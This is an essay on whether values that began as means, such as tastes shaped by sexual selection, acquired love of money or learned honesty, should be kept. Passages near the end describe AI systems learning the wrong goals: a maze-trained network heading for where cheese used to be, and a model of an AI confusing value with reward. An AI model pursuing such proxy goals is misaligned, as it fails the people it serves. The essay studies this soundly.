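Parental love, curiosity, friendship and fairness all have plausible evolutionary functions, but a sense of beauty may not have one. Someone who stops on a bridge to watch the sunset gets only the sight, and biologists since Darwin have disagreed about whether such tastes helped our ancestors. If some of these tastes didn't help, they didn't begin as means in the evolutionary sense, and a person who discarded every desire that began that way would keep them.

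### What female birds choose

Charles Darwin proposed sexual selection, in which a trait spreads because it wins mates, to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train, which don't seem to help the birds survive. In *Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that female birds choose largely by the males' external attractions, though he thought vigour and courage counted too. He didn't claim to know why females liked particular ornaments. *Darwin Versus Wallace* (Davis and Arnocky, 2022) quotes him presuming that nobody can explain why certain bright colours give pleasure, any more than why certain flavours do.

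Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, at first agreed with Darwin about female choice but changed his mind in about 1876. He saw no proof that slight differences in display affected a female's choice. He thought bright ornaments were signs of vigour that also helped birds recognise their own species and frighten predators.

A hen who likes bright feathers presumably just likes them. If Wallace's view of ornaments is correct and hens do choose mates by them, the same taste led her ancestors to healthy mates, but if Darwin was right, it may have led them only to mates with bright feathers.

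### Ornaments as signals of quality

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that ornaments are reliable signs of quality because they burden the animals that grow them. On this account, only a peacock in excellent condition can bear the burden of a splendid tail, so a female who picks a male with one gets a healthy mate.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call this idea erroneous, and an example with invented numbers helps explain why. Suppose a long tail adds 10 to a male's fitness through extra matings, but growing it subtracts 4 if he is healthy and 12 if he is sick. A healthy male gains 6 overall and a sick male would lose 2, so only healthy males grow long tails and females can trust them. Now suppose growing the tail subtracts nothing from a healthy male's fitness. Females can trust it just as much, because a sick male would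 still lose 2. But if growing it subtracted 4 from both males' fitness, sick males would grow long tails too, and females could not use them to identify healthy males, even though every long-tailed male would still bear a burden.

So the tail is reliable because a male that cheated would lose more than he gained, however much the tail burdens an honest male. Vetmeduni (2023), Vienna's veterinary university, reports a later model that supports this correction. Signals in the model stay honest because a trade-off puts deceivers at a disadvantage, rather than because the signals themselves are a burden.

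Whether real ornaments indicate quality is less clear. Davis and Arnocky describe studies in which peacocks with more eyespots on their trains mated more and had larger offspring that survived better. In another study, males with longer trains were heavier and did better on one measure of immunity but worse on another, and eyespots didn't predict body condition. The train also doesn't seem to hamper the birds' movement. Reviews of many species give mixed support to the idea that females prefer ornamented males because ornaments indicate good genes.

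### How a preference can spread without being useful

The geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested that an ornament and a preference for it could reinforce each other. Suppose some females happen to prefer long tails. Their offspring tend to inherit the preference from their mother and a long tail from their father, so the genes for both occur together more often than by chance. If enough females have the preference, long-tailed males get more mates and the genes for long tails spread. The genes for the preference spread with them, which gives long-tailed males an even greater advantage. This continues until long tails kill too many of the males that have them.

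In the early 1980s, Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick worked out the mathematics. In a simplified version, let t be the average tail length, in centimetres beyond the length that is best for survival, and let p be the average length that females prefer, measured in the same way. Mate choice pushes tails towards p with a strength proportional to p − t, and the risk of death pushes them back towards 0 with a strength proportional to t. If both pushes are equally strong per centimetre, tails stop changing when

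p − t = t, or p = 2t

Here p is the tail size females prefer and t is the tail size males have. If females prefer 20, tails settle at 10, and if they prefer 60, tails settle at 30. Choosing does not reduce a female's fitness in this model, so selection does not favour one value of p over another. Every point on the line p = 2t is a possible equilibrium.

The effect of a disturbance depends on how closely the preference and the ornament are genetically linked. Suppose that p is 20 and t is 10 when p rises by chance to 23. Tails start to grow, and the genetic link makes the preference grow too. If p rises by half a centimetre for each centimetre that selection adds to t, the population settles at a new equilibrium of t = 12 and p = 24. If p instead rises by three centimetres, the gap between p and 2t keeps widening and tails grow faster and faster, which is called the runaway process.

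Two populations that began alike could therefore end up with very different ornaments, neither of which is a sign of health. But if choosing puts females at even a slight disadvantage, for example because they spend time comparing males, selection also acts directly on the preference, and most of the points where a population could settle disappear.

### Frogs that liked the ornament before it existed

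Fisher's process doesn't explain why females have any preference to begin with. One answer comes from the túngara frog, whose males make a simple call and can add short notes called chucks. Females choose the complex call about 84 per cent of the time. Michael Ryan, who discovered this preference with A. Stanley Rand, argued that it is older than the chucks. Part of his evidence was that females of a related species also prefer calls with chucks, although their own males never make them. The inference would fail if that species' ancestors had once made chucks.

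Mendelson and Ryan argue more generally that animal brains respond most to features of the environment that matter for survival, and that males evolve displays that take advantage of this. The frogs' hearing would then have an evolutionary function even if their liking for chucks had none. Bats that eat túngara frogs and flies that suck their blood also prefer calls with chucks, according to Popular Science's *Even humans love a good mating call*. A call that is easier to locate would help them find a meal, so their preference may be useful even if the female frog's isn't.

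These accounts can all be true of the same ornament. Females might first notice long tails because large things are easy to see. Runaway selection might then exaggerate the preference, and the tails might become so long that only healthy males can grow them.

### Which explanation should biologists assume?

The ornithologist Richard Prum thinks that biologists should treat the Lande–Kirkpatrick model as the null hypothesis, the explanation they accept until they can reject it with data. Anyone who claims that an ornament signals health would have to show it. He has a point that the rival view is hard to refute. Davis and Arnocky note that investing in an ornament can damage a male's health, so a defender of the handicap principle can count a positive, negative or absent link between ornament and health as support.

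Critics reply that Prum gives the runaway model, which he favours, an unfair advantage by treating it as the null hypothesis. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes the blog Why Evolution Is True, accepts in *A critical review of Prum’s “The Evolution of Beauty” in Evolution* (2018) that the model may well be correct, but says there isn't enough evidence to prefer it to the others. In *A new review (and critique) of Richard Prum’s book on sexual selection* (2018), he objects that the model can't serve as a null because it makes assumptions too. The American Birding Association (2019) reports that the scientific reviews also criticise Prum for being unclear about what a null hypothesis is.

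The critics seem right that failing to reject the null doesn't show that a runaway occurred. If a study of 30 peacocks finds no link between train length and health, the link might still exist and be too weak for the study to detect. But Prum seems right that nobody should assume a function without evidence. For most ornaments, it's probably reasonable to conclude that we don't know whether they evolved for a function.

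### From mates to music and mountains

Fisher's process can't directly explain why people love mountains, because it needs an ornament and a preference that the same animals inherit, and a mountain isn't an inherited trait. It might apply to singing, if singers attracted mates. In *Coevolutionary aesthetics in human and biotic artworlds* (2013), Prum compares changes in human art with organic evolution. A musical fashion and the taste for it may well reinforce each other, but people can pick up both from their friends in a single summer, without any genetic link.

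Biases in hearing and sight are easier to apply to art, because people hear voices, birds and violins with the same ears. In *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals* (2026), James, Woolley and colleagues tested whether people share animals' tastes by playing 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species to 4,196 people online and asking which of each pair they liked more. Earlier research had established which sound in each pair the animals preferred.

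| Pairs included | How often people chose the animals' favourite |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 54.0% |
| Animals preferred one sound by at least 2 to 1 | 56.4% |
| Animals preferred one sound by at least 3 to 1 | 59.5% |

People would have agreed with the animals half the time by guessing, so the effect is small. They shared the frogs' preference for lower calls and liked added trills, clicks and chucks. But they preferred the songs of zebra finches raised without a tutor, and zebra finches like those songs less. Birders and expert musicians agreed with the animals no more than anyone else did.

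The study supports the idea that some tastes come from widely shared features of hearing, since the participants were not judging frogs as potential mates. But it leaves most of human taste unexplained, and other recent comparisons between species are also mixed. Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, found signs that both people and budgerigars, a kind of parrot, like moderately complex sequences of tones best. Yet *Is consonance attractive to budgerigars?* found no evidence that the birds prefer the harmonious combinations of notes that much human music depends on. Species with similar preferences can also process sounds differently. University of Amsterdam's *Humans and songbirds hear the same sounds, but organize them differently* (2026) reports that people and songbirds use markedly different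 strategies to recognise sequences of complex sounds.

### The savanna hypothesis

According to the savanna hypothesis, people like open grassland with scattered trees because their ancestors evolved in such places in East Africa, and those drawn to them found food, water and safety.

Balling and Falk (1982) tested this with 20 slides, four each of savanna, desert and three kinds of forest. People rated on a six-point scale how much they would like to live in each place and how much they would like to visit. Primary-school children preferred savanna to everything else. From mid-adolescence on, people liked more familiar natural environments as much as savanna. Balling and Falk concluded that the results gave the hypothesis limited support.

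Their explanation is that experience gradually covers up an inborn preference. But the children might have liked savanna because it looks like a park. *Evolutionary Influence on Human Landscape Preference* (Falk and Balling, 2010) later reported showing photographs of the same five environments to people in the rainforest belt of Nigeria, who overwhelmingly chose savanna as the best place to live. Familiarity with rainforest can't explain that choice. However, the same two researchers ran both studies, and the earlier one used only four slides of each environment, so a few attractive photographs could have made a large difference.

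Neither study asked which landscape was the most beautiful. Someone who lives in a rainforest might choose savanna because it looks easier to farm, which would be a judgement about means.

Children's tastes may not be a good guide to what is inborn either. *The gradual development of the preference for natural environments* (Meidenbauer, Stenfors et al., 2019) found that children aged 4 to 11 didn't share adults' preference for natural over built scenes. The University of Chicago adds that older children's preferences were increasingly like their parents'. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a child could prefer cities to countryside and still like savanna best among wild places. But it suggests that upbringing strongly influences which places people like. An inherited liking for savanna is possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

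### Why people make music

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks music is an evolutionary by-product that stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech and recognising emotion in a voice. He compares it to cheesecake, which people enjoy because it combines sugar and fat, although selection never favoured a taste for cheesecake itself.

Geoffrey Miller, another psychologist, follows Darwin and treats music as courtship. *Musicality in human vocal communication* cites evidence that women prefer composers of more complex music around ovulation, which would fit this theory. But people also sing at funerals, at work and before battle, and children and the very old enjoy music too. *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* uses this variety as an objection to the courtship theory.

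It fits better with the view of Patrick Savage and colleagues, who think music evolved because it strengthens social bonds. Dunbar (2023), in *The origins and function of musical performance*, supports this with experiments suggesting that performing music activates the brain's endorphin system, which is important for bonding in primates. He regards courtship and other uses as secondary. But he says that laughter, feasting and storytelling work through the same bonding mechanism. Feasts bring people together, and nobody infers that hunger evolved for that purpose, so music's effect on bonding doesn't establish that selection favoured music for that reason.

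Samuel Mehr and colleagues propose instead that music began as a credible signal. A group that sings and dances in time has evidently practised together, which shows outsiders that it is a strong alliance, and a parent who sings to a baby shows the baby that someone is paying attention. *The adaptive role of musicality in human evolution* describes one test of the theory, a study of singing by five hunter-gatherer women in the Republic of Congo. Observing when five people sing today can't reveal much about why people's distant ancestors began to sing.

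New theories are still appearing. *Three evolutionary functions of human music* (2026) suggests that music evolved for defence against predators, obtaining food and preparing for war. *Nocturnal selective pressures on the evolution of human musicality* (2023) points out that most theories of why music evolved are compatible. *Love songs and serenades* (2024) suggests that music for bonding may have come before music for courtship, but says this is difficult to test. Selection could have favoured singing in groups, while the pleasure of listening alone to a string quartet was a by-product. Current evidence doesn't settle how much of music was selected for and how much is a by-product.

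### Keeping only the useless tastes

Suppose Nadia loves the sound of bells and the sight of open grassland. Scientists then find that her liking for bells is an accident of how ears work, and that her liking for grassland helped her ancestors find food. If she kept only the values that did not begin as means to something else, she would keep her love of bells but give up her love of grassland.

It is hard to see why she would want this. She enjoys both for their own sake and has never thought of either as a means to something else. If their different histories matter to her at all, she might be fonder of the taste that helped keep her ancestors alive.

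A person's liking for bells is no more her own than her love of grassland, even if only the love of grassland evolved because it aided reproduction. Her genes and the structure of her ears produced her liking for bells, and she chose neither. She might still prefer the useless taste because she dislikes the thought that natural selection gave her the other one to make her reproduce. But selection had no purpose, so giving up her love of grassland wouldn't free her from anyone's plan.

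A defender of the filter could treat the two tastes alike by saying that a by-product of something useful also began as a means. Hearing is useful, so the filter would reject the taste for bells too. This makes the filter more consistent, but it would then reject anything that depends on a useful organ or ability. Nadia's capacity for reflection is presumably useful too, or a by-product of something that was, and she needs it to apply the filter.

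Under runaway selection, whether a female's preference for long tails counts as a means to reproduction would depend on whether males' tails are still getting longer from one generation to the next. While they are, a female who prefers long tails tends to have sons who attract more mates, so one could say that her preference serves reproduction. Once the population reaches equilibrium, the extra matings from a slightly longer tail only make up for the extra deaths, and her sons do no better than anyone else's.

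Beauty may therefore be an exception to the claim that nearly everything people want for its own sake began as a means, at least in the evolutionary sense. If so, a filter that removes values that began as means would not remove everything. But a person who applied it might still value bells and birdsong and no longer want to see her children, and nobody would choose that as an improvement.

Nadia might also sing in a choir. Under the filter, she should keep enjoying it if Pinker is right and stop enjoying it if Savage is right.

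## Money, honesty and other ends acquired by learning

Children learn to want money because it buys sweets and toys, so the desire begins as a means within one lifetime, and usually in the child's own mind. People can probably remember why they first wanted pocket money, but they would need a biologist to tell them why they enjoy singing in a choir. They acquire honesty, good workmanship and devotion to a subject in partly the same way as the desire for money, and most would want to keep those values. If any desire deserves discarding because it began as a means, a rich man's wish for money he will never spend looks like a good candidate.

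### Mill on money and virtue

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He admitted that many people also want money and virtue for their own sake, and he explained this by association. In his view, money has no more appeal in itself than a pile of shiny pebbles, but it helps people get almost everything else they want, so they connect it with those satisfactions and come to want the money itself. Mill noticed that the desire to own money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing while the desires that money would satisfy fade.

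Mill thought virtue had the same kind of history. People first want to do right because it brings them pleasure and, above all, protects them from pain. Some later come to love virtue for itself, even when it does no further good. Mill may have underestimated how much of this is inborn, since even toddlers help others, but parents surely teach a good deal of honesty through praise and punishment.

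Mill thinks the love of money and the love of virtue arise in the same way, but he judges them by their effects on other people. He tolerates the love of money only until it does more harm than good to the general happiness, because greed often makes a person harmful to those around him. He wants people to cultivate the love of virtue as far as they can, since nothing makes a person a greater blessing to others than loving virtue for itself. He also thinks life would be poor if people couldn't acquire ends like these, because the new pleasures can last longer than the primitive ones and fill more of a life.

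In the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore objects that Mill contradicts himself, because people can't want money for itself if they want only pleasure. Mill's answer is that a miser wants money as part of his happiness, since having it makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy. Whoever is right about pleasure, Mill is right that the miser doesn't want his hoard for what it would buy.

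### How a token acquires value

Association is a vague idea, but computer scientists have a precise version of it called temporal-difference learning, which neuroscientists also use to model how brains learn from reward. The learner keeps an estimate of how much reward each situation leads to, and corrects the estimate after every step:

new V = V + a × (r + g × V′ − V)

Here V is the current estimate for a situation, r is the reward in that situation, and V′ is the estimate for the next situation. The discount g makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate a sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

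Suppose a monkey gets a token and exchanges it one step later for food worth 1. Let g be 0.9 and a be 0.1. The token itself provides no reward, so r is 0. The first exchange raises the token's value from 0 to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the second raises it to 0.09 + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.09) = 0.171. The value keeps rising towards 0.9, where the correction would be 0. A lever that delivers the token one step earlier can then acquire a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the rule passes value back along the chain.

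If the experimenter stops exchanging tokens, V′ becomes 0, and every further token multiplies the value by 0.9. After ten trials the value has fallen to about 0.31, and after fifty it is below 0.005. Animals' behaviour declines in a similar way when rewards stop, which psychologists call extinction. Something that gained its value by leading to a reward therefore tends to lose that value once the reward is gone. This is a problem for Mill's account of the miser. If he never spends his money, it leads to nothing else he enjoys, and the rule predicts that he will gradually lose interest in it.

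The rule lowers a value only through new experiences. Allport describes a former sailor who first loved the sea because it earned him a living. He is now a wealthy banker but longs for the sea more than ever. Temporal-difference learning can explain part of this, because he hasn't been on any voyages that failed to pay. But it also implies that a few dozen unpaid voyages would end his longing, which seems doubtful. Allport's good workman is harder to explain. He still does careful work every day, although his security and other people's praise no longer depend on it and it may even lose him money, so he has had plenty of experiences that should have lowered its value.

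People can also drop a value without any trials. If a government announces that an old banknote will be worthless tomorrow, nobody needs to fail to buy bread with it ten times. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula for values that depend on beliefs like this:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

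V(o) is the total value of an outcome o to a person, and r(o) is its intrinsic value, the part that doesn't depend on what it leads to. Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of x. His example is a woman called Miriam who wants a flu vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and that she thinks vaccination would reduce her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Her expected value is −0.5 with the vaccination and −2 without it, so the vaccination is worth 1.5 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, the vaccination immediately becomes worth nothing to her.

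On this account, a person can have an instrumental value without any history of reward. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, even if the stranger has never seen a scorpion or thought about the question. The preference follows from the stranger's wish to stay healthy and his beliefs about scorpions.

The formula distinguishes a shopper, for whom money has an r of 0 and all its value is impact, from a miser, for whom its r is above 0. But the formula takes r as given, so it doesn't explain how the r of money would rise from 0 as a poor boy became a rich miser.

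### Does functional autonomy explain the change?

Allport's term for this change, functional autonomy, means that an adult motive can grow out of an earlier one and then operate without it. Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote his later definition, which adds that the tensions behind the new motive must differ in kind from those behind the old one. Allport intended the idea as an alternative to theories, such as Freud's, that traced an adult's interests to a few instincts. Such a theory would attribute a pianist's devotion to music to sex or self-assertion. Allport replied that the motives driving a person must be active in the present.

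That is a sensible reply to Freud, but it describes the change and not its cause. The psychologist William McDougall had already raised a difficulty for an earlier version of the theory. If practice turns a skill into a motive, people's most practised skills should be their strongest motives. Yet adults don't usually get dressed for the love of it, and they walk mostly to get somewhere.

Allport accepted the criticism and amended the theory, proposing that a skill motivates people in itself only while they are still mastering it. A toddler learning to walk does it for its own sake, and so does someone learning to drive. Once driving becomes automatic, they do it only to get places. Scholars never run out of problems and craftsmen never perfect their craft, so their interests last.

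This amendment makes the theory more than a label, because it predicts which motives should last and which should die away. It explains the miser fairly well, since he can always have more money. But people also return to things they have finished. A retired pianist may play the same easy waltz every evening for twenty years with no thought of improving it. Allport concedes in a footnote that some people like walking or talking for its own sake long after mastering it.

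The amendment also fails to explain why so few unfinished skills become passions. Many people spend decades in jobs they never master or learn to love. Others love sailing from their first afternoon, before it has been a means to anything. Incompleteness alone doesn't explain the difference.

According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, the term has disappeared from psychology, perhaps because the theories Allport argued against have lost their influence. This is plausible, since psychologists who no longer assume that every adult motive draws its energy from a childhood drive have less need of a special word for motives that don't.

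### What could keep an acquired end going?

Habit is the simplest candidate. In the standard experiment, called outcome devaluation, an animal learns to do something for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, perhaps by letting the animal eat its fill, and checks whether the animal still performs the action. Allport cites an early version from 1917, in which rats learned a habit only when hungry but often performed it later when full. In another experiment, rats kept using a long, difficult path for a while after learning a short, easy one.

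In his most striking example, an experimenter put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears and again four days later, which made the rats scratch to clean it off. A month after the start, the experimenter could find no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making many cleaning movements.

These experiments show that behaviour can outlast its purpose, at least for a time, but not that the rats had come to want anything new. Mill's distinction between will and desire is needed here. He says that people keep doing many things from habit that they once did for a reason, sometimes against their own considered preference. A man who absent-mindedly drives to his old office on his day off is annoyed when he notices, and would happily be rid of the habit. Habit may help explain why Allport's workman works carefully, but it doesn't explain why he would be upset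 to find himself doing shoddy work.

Sometimes the activity brings a reward of its own. Allport describes a young woman who looks after an unwanted baby because she fears the neighbours' criticism and hopes for support in old age. She comes to love the child and sticks by him even when he grows up to be a criminal who costs her money. Allport thinks her devotion grew out of practice. But natural selection may have disposed her to love a baby she cares for, in which case her first motives only kept her near the baby long enough for love to develop, and did not turn into love themselves.

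The temporal-difference rule allows for this too. Suppose a student takes geology to please his parents and learns to value it at 0.9. His parents then lose interest, but he finds that the rocks themselves are worth 0.3 to him, perhaps because he is curious. The value he places on geology will then fall to 0.3, not to zero. This may well be the most common way that compulsory courses produce lifelong interests. If so, these courses introduce students to something they were already disposed to enjoy.

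Acquired ends may also persist because they affect what people experience. Allport reports that people with strong aesthetic interests respond faster to words connected with art, notice and remember more about art in a newspaper, and rate aesthetic qualities highly when they judge other people. He describes an interest as silently selecting whatever behaviour suits it. The AI alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope include a similar idea in their shard theory, in which goals that people learn from reward steer their later experience in ways that preserve those goals.

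An honest woman, for example, may turn down a job that involves lying and choose friends who value frankness. Her friends appreciate her honesty, and she rarely finds out what she might have gained by lying. In terms of the rule, she avoids the trials that would lower the value of honesty. This plausibly explains why her honesty lasts, but it doesn't show that honesty is good for her, because a heroin user who spends his time with other users and avoids his family protects his habit in much the same way.

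Commitments can have a similar effect. Allport cites experiments in which people returned to interrupted tasks despite considerable opposition, and others in which trivial tasks, taken up casually, almost haunted people until they finished them. He also describes a businessman who is secure for life but ruins his health, and sometimes his fortune, to carry out his plans. Mill suggests that people first decide to do something because they want it, but once the purpose is habitual, they may want it only because they decided on it.

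People can finish something without loving it. A doctoral student may complete a thesis she has come to hate because she has already told everyone she will. Commitment seems more likely to produce a lasting end when it rearranges the rest of a person's life. If a woman has been a nurse for thirty years, her friendships, routines and self-image may all depend on nursing, and she couldn't replace it without changing most of them.

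More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Habit could keep a man at his workbench while the work also brings him new rewards, friends and plans. But the explanations predict different things if his circumstances change. A few weeks away might be enough to make him stop if habit alone kept him there, whereas a man who enjoys working with wood will probably start carving on holiday.

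### When strategies harden

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks such cases cast doubt on the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals. In his account, people start with some early values and develop strategies for achieving them, which become entrenched and lead to further strategies. Ngo compares this with genes. Plants have kept the genes for chlorophyll for an extremely long time because so many later genes work only alongside them that a replacement is hard to find. Their persistence might suggest that they are the purpose of the other genes, but a workable replacement could evolve.

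On this view, we can describe a person by saying which goals have power over which others and which are easiest to replace, without calling any of them terminal. Ngo also thinks the process is often welcome. Children begin with vague values and, in pursuing them, develop richer ones that satisfy the old values and go well beyond them.

One objection compares goals with the staff of a growing company. The founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others. Most employees who stop being useful lose their jobs, but some are hard to dismiss, and the staff may eventually change the company's purpose. If the founders could have prevented this without giving anything up, it seems they should have. Ngo's picture makes most sense if they couldn't, because every new employee has some influence. But people run errands all the time without acquiring a new end. For example, a man who carries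 his car keys in order to buy chocolate doesn't normally come to value the keys for their own sake.

The distinction between instrumental and terminal value also holds after a means has become an end, because it concerns what a desire depends on now. The nurse may be unsure whether she values nursing for its own sake. If she inherited a fortune, made new friends and still volunteered on a ward, that would be fairly good evidence that she does. Ngo is probably right that many adult goals mix the two kinds of value, and that a person can't always say which goals support the others, but the two kinds are still different.

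### Strengthened by reward or wanted for the sake of reward

In *AI Goals Forecast* (2025), a discussion of what goals future AI systems will acquire, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses people as a comparison. He argues that the goals people learn from innate reward signals usually aren't means to reward. Dopamine and other processes in the brain strengthen some connections and weaken others throughout life, yet most people don't devote themselves to having their connections strengthened. They care about their reputation, their careers, honesty or making the world better. Kokotajlo thinks people learn these things as goals because they are easy to notice and pursuing them successfully tends to go along with reinforcement.

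He illustrates this with an experiment on a small neural network trained to find cheese in virtual mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right, and the network was rewarded for reaching it. When researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the top right-hand corner, because it had learned to head for the place where the cheese used to be.

An honest person might be similar in that praise can cause her honesty without being her goal. Suppose Lena's parents praised her whenever she admitted to breaking something, and the praise taught her to tell the truth. At forty, she tells a shopkeeper that he has given her too much change, even though her parents will never hear of it.

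One argument is that learning should eventually turn Lena into someone who pursues only reward. Such a person would get more reward whenever honesty and reward conflict, so each conflict should weaken Lena's honesty a little. Kokotajlo, who considers this argument for AI systems, replies that such conflicts may be rare and that training doesn't go on forever. He adds that most people don't end up this way, with drug addicts and committed egoists as possible exceptions. His account of human learning is a reasonable guess, and he reports no experiment on how people acquire honesty. But it is hard to deny the observation he starts from, that people who were rewarded for honesty as children don't normally ask what reward they can expect before telling the truth.

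This also answers the suggestion that all learned values are leftovers. In the ordinary sense, a leftover is something that remains after its purpose has gone. Lena's honesty still benefits her by making people trust her. A geologist's interest may still bring the reward that first strengthened it. If Byrnes is right that boredom is inborn, new discoveries should keep relieving it throughout the geologist's life. Even where the reward has stopped, Lena never shared any purpose the reward signal had. "Leftover" fits much better in the case of the man who saved for a house, because he had a purpose and has achieved it.

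Some people reason themselves out of honesty. A salesman whose new job rewards lying might decide that honesty was only a way of getting on with people, that lying now works better, and that his guilty conscience is a childish habit. He is applying the filter by origin to himself. If he had valued honesty only as a means, he would have no guilt to overcome. He has explained why his parents taught him to be honest, and he treats their reason as his own.

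He may also become harder to rely on, which is a practical loss. Mill wanted people to make doing right a firm habit, independent of pleasure and pain, because both they and others need to rely on their conduct. A salesman who recalculates before every statement gives his customers less reason to trust him, just as Maya had less reason to rely on Tom.

### How a small confusion can do great harm

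Taking a means for an end can still be a serious mistake. Marklund and colleagues show this with a model of an AI system that pursues slightly wrong goals. The model has three states, called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. The common state is worth 0 and usually lasts a long time. The instrumental goal is worth -1, and the system has to pass through it to reach the terminal goal. The terminal goal is worth a large amount and leads straight back to the common state.

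A man who loves giving dinner parties but dislikes cooking could be in the same position. Suppose his friends are rarely free, and he waits 100 ordinary days on average for a chance to invite them. He then cooks for a day, worth −1 to him, and has the party the next day, worth 100. The cycle lasts 102 days on average, so he gets 99/102, or about 0.97, per day.

Now suppose he slightly confuses how good a day is in itself with how good it is once he counts what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues represent this as

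mistaken reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the degree of confusion. Value includes what follows, so a cooking day has nearly as much value as the party. The table shows the result if β is 0.05, with value measured relative to an ordinary day.

| Kind of day | Reward | Value | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking | −1 | 97 | 3.9 |
| Party | 100 | 99 | 100 |

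By the mistaken measure, the usual cycle is worth only about 1 per day, because it includes 100 ordinary days, while cooking every day is worth 3.9. So he cooks every day, never invites anyone, and gets −1 a day by his real measure, which is the worst result possible. With these numbers, any β above about 2 per cent is enough to cause this.

Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their three-state example, and they say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases. They expect the problem to arise wherever the best states can't be visited often and a poor but promising state is easy to stay in. Saving money for rare pleasures fits this description well.

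They also explain how an AI system might acquire the confusion. Engineers often train a system by showing it people's choices and letting it infer what they find rewarding. But people choose partly for the sake of what comes later. If the system compares single steps and assumes that people choose only for immediate reward, it will mistake their value for their reward. Children could make a similar mistake about their parents. A girl who watches her parents work overtime for years instead of spending weekends at home might conclude that money is good in itself, although they only wanted to pay for her education. She would then value money as an end without ever having valued it as a means.

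This is a mistake in the model because the original reward stays fixed and is the measure of everything else. But a person's likes can change. If the man at the stove has come to enjoy cooking, a day of it is no longer worth −1 to him, and he may be living quite well without any parties. If he still dislikes it and is exhausted and lonely, he should stop cooking and call his friends. He began cooking as a means to a party in both cases, so he can't tell from how he began which case he is in.

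## Whether evolutionary explanations undermine values

A father who learns why natural selection favours parental love doesn't usually love his daughter any less. But he probably also believes that her life would matter even if he and everyone else stopped caring about her. Philosophers who offer debunking arguments think the origin of such a belief can give him reason to trust it less, even if he never loved her as a means to anything.

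### How the cause of a belief can undermine it

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives such arguments a simple general form:

1. A certain process explains why someone has a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth about the matter.
3. Therefore, the belief is unjustified.

Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo, in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, give the example of a virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. Suppose Omar believes this, and a doctor tells him he has the virus. He would have believed it even if sunlight were harmless, so he should stop relying on the belief. The diagnosis doesn't show that sunlight is safe, so he needs to find out some other way, perhaps by asking a dermatologist.

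A process tracks the truth if it is more likely to lead someone to believe a claim when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a person will come to believe it 90 per cent of the time if it is true and 30 per cent of the time if it is false. Learning that they believe it raises the probability of the claim to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. If they would come to believe it 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was true, their belief is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50 per cent.

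Every belief has causes, and most of them don't discredit it. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. If the disease only got Marx interested in the subject and he then found good reasons for his views, it doesn't discredit them. The argument works only if the cause leaves no room for good reasons. It is therefore most threatening to beliefs that people can't support with further reasons, which seem to include many beliefs about what is good in itself. A doctor can defend the value of an anaesthetic by saying that it prevents pain, but she may have nothing to add if someone asks why pain is bad.

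The philosopher Derek Parfit thought evolutionary explanations had a smaller effect. Most people would rather have had a long pain yesterday than face a shorter one today, and selection could easily explain this, since nobody can avoid a pain that is over. Parfit held that this explanation rules out arguing that the preference must be rational because everyone has it, but leaves open whether it is rational. Kahane replies that if only intuition supports the belief that the preference is rational, an explanation that discredits the intuition leaves the belief unsupported.

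Philosophers also use arguments of this kind outside ethics. Korman's *Debunking arguments* lists debates about colour, mathematics, free will, religion and time, among others.

### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street makes the best-known evolutionary argument against realism about value in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Realism is the view that some things are valuable independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. Evaluative attitudes include desires, feelings of approval and considered judgements.

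Street starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced human values. People in very different cultures think that they have reason to stay alive, help their families and repay kindness. A creature that thought it should attack its own young would leave few descendants. She thinks selection acted on tendencies simpler than full moral judgements, like a chimpanzee's sense that another's help calls for help in return, and that these tendencies later affected what people concluded when they could reflect. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often have felt that they ought to kill other men's children. Street admits that her account is speculative in its details and that culture and reflection have also shaped values.

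A realist then has to say whether selection had anything to do with the independent truths about value. Street compares the view that it didn't to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course, so that the boat could arrive only by luck. If there were 20 separate yes-or-no questions about value, and selection had shaped our answer to each independently of the truth, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in a million. Real questions about value have many more than two possible answers. A realist who takes this view should therefore conclude that most of our evaluative judgements are probably wrong, which is very hard to believe.

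Suppose instead that selection did lead people towards the truth. The obvious explanation, which Street calls the tracking account, is that ancestors who could recognise what was valuable had more descendants, just as faster cheetahs did. She points out that this is a scientific hypothesis and has to compete with a simpler one, the adaptive link account. On that account, parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and more of their children survived. The further claim that the parents were *right* to think so doesn't help explain how many survived.

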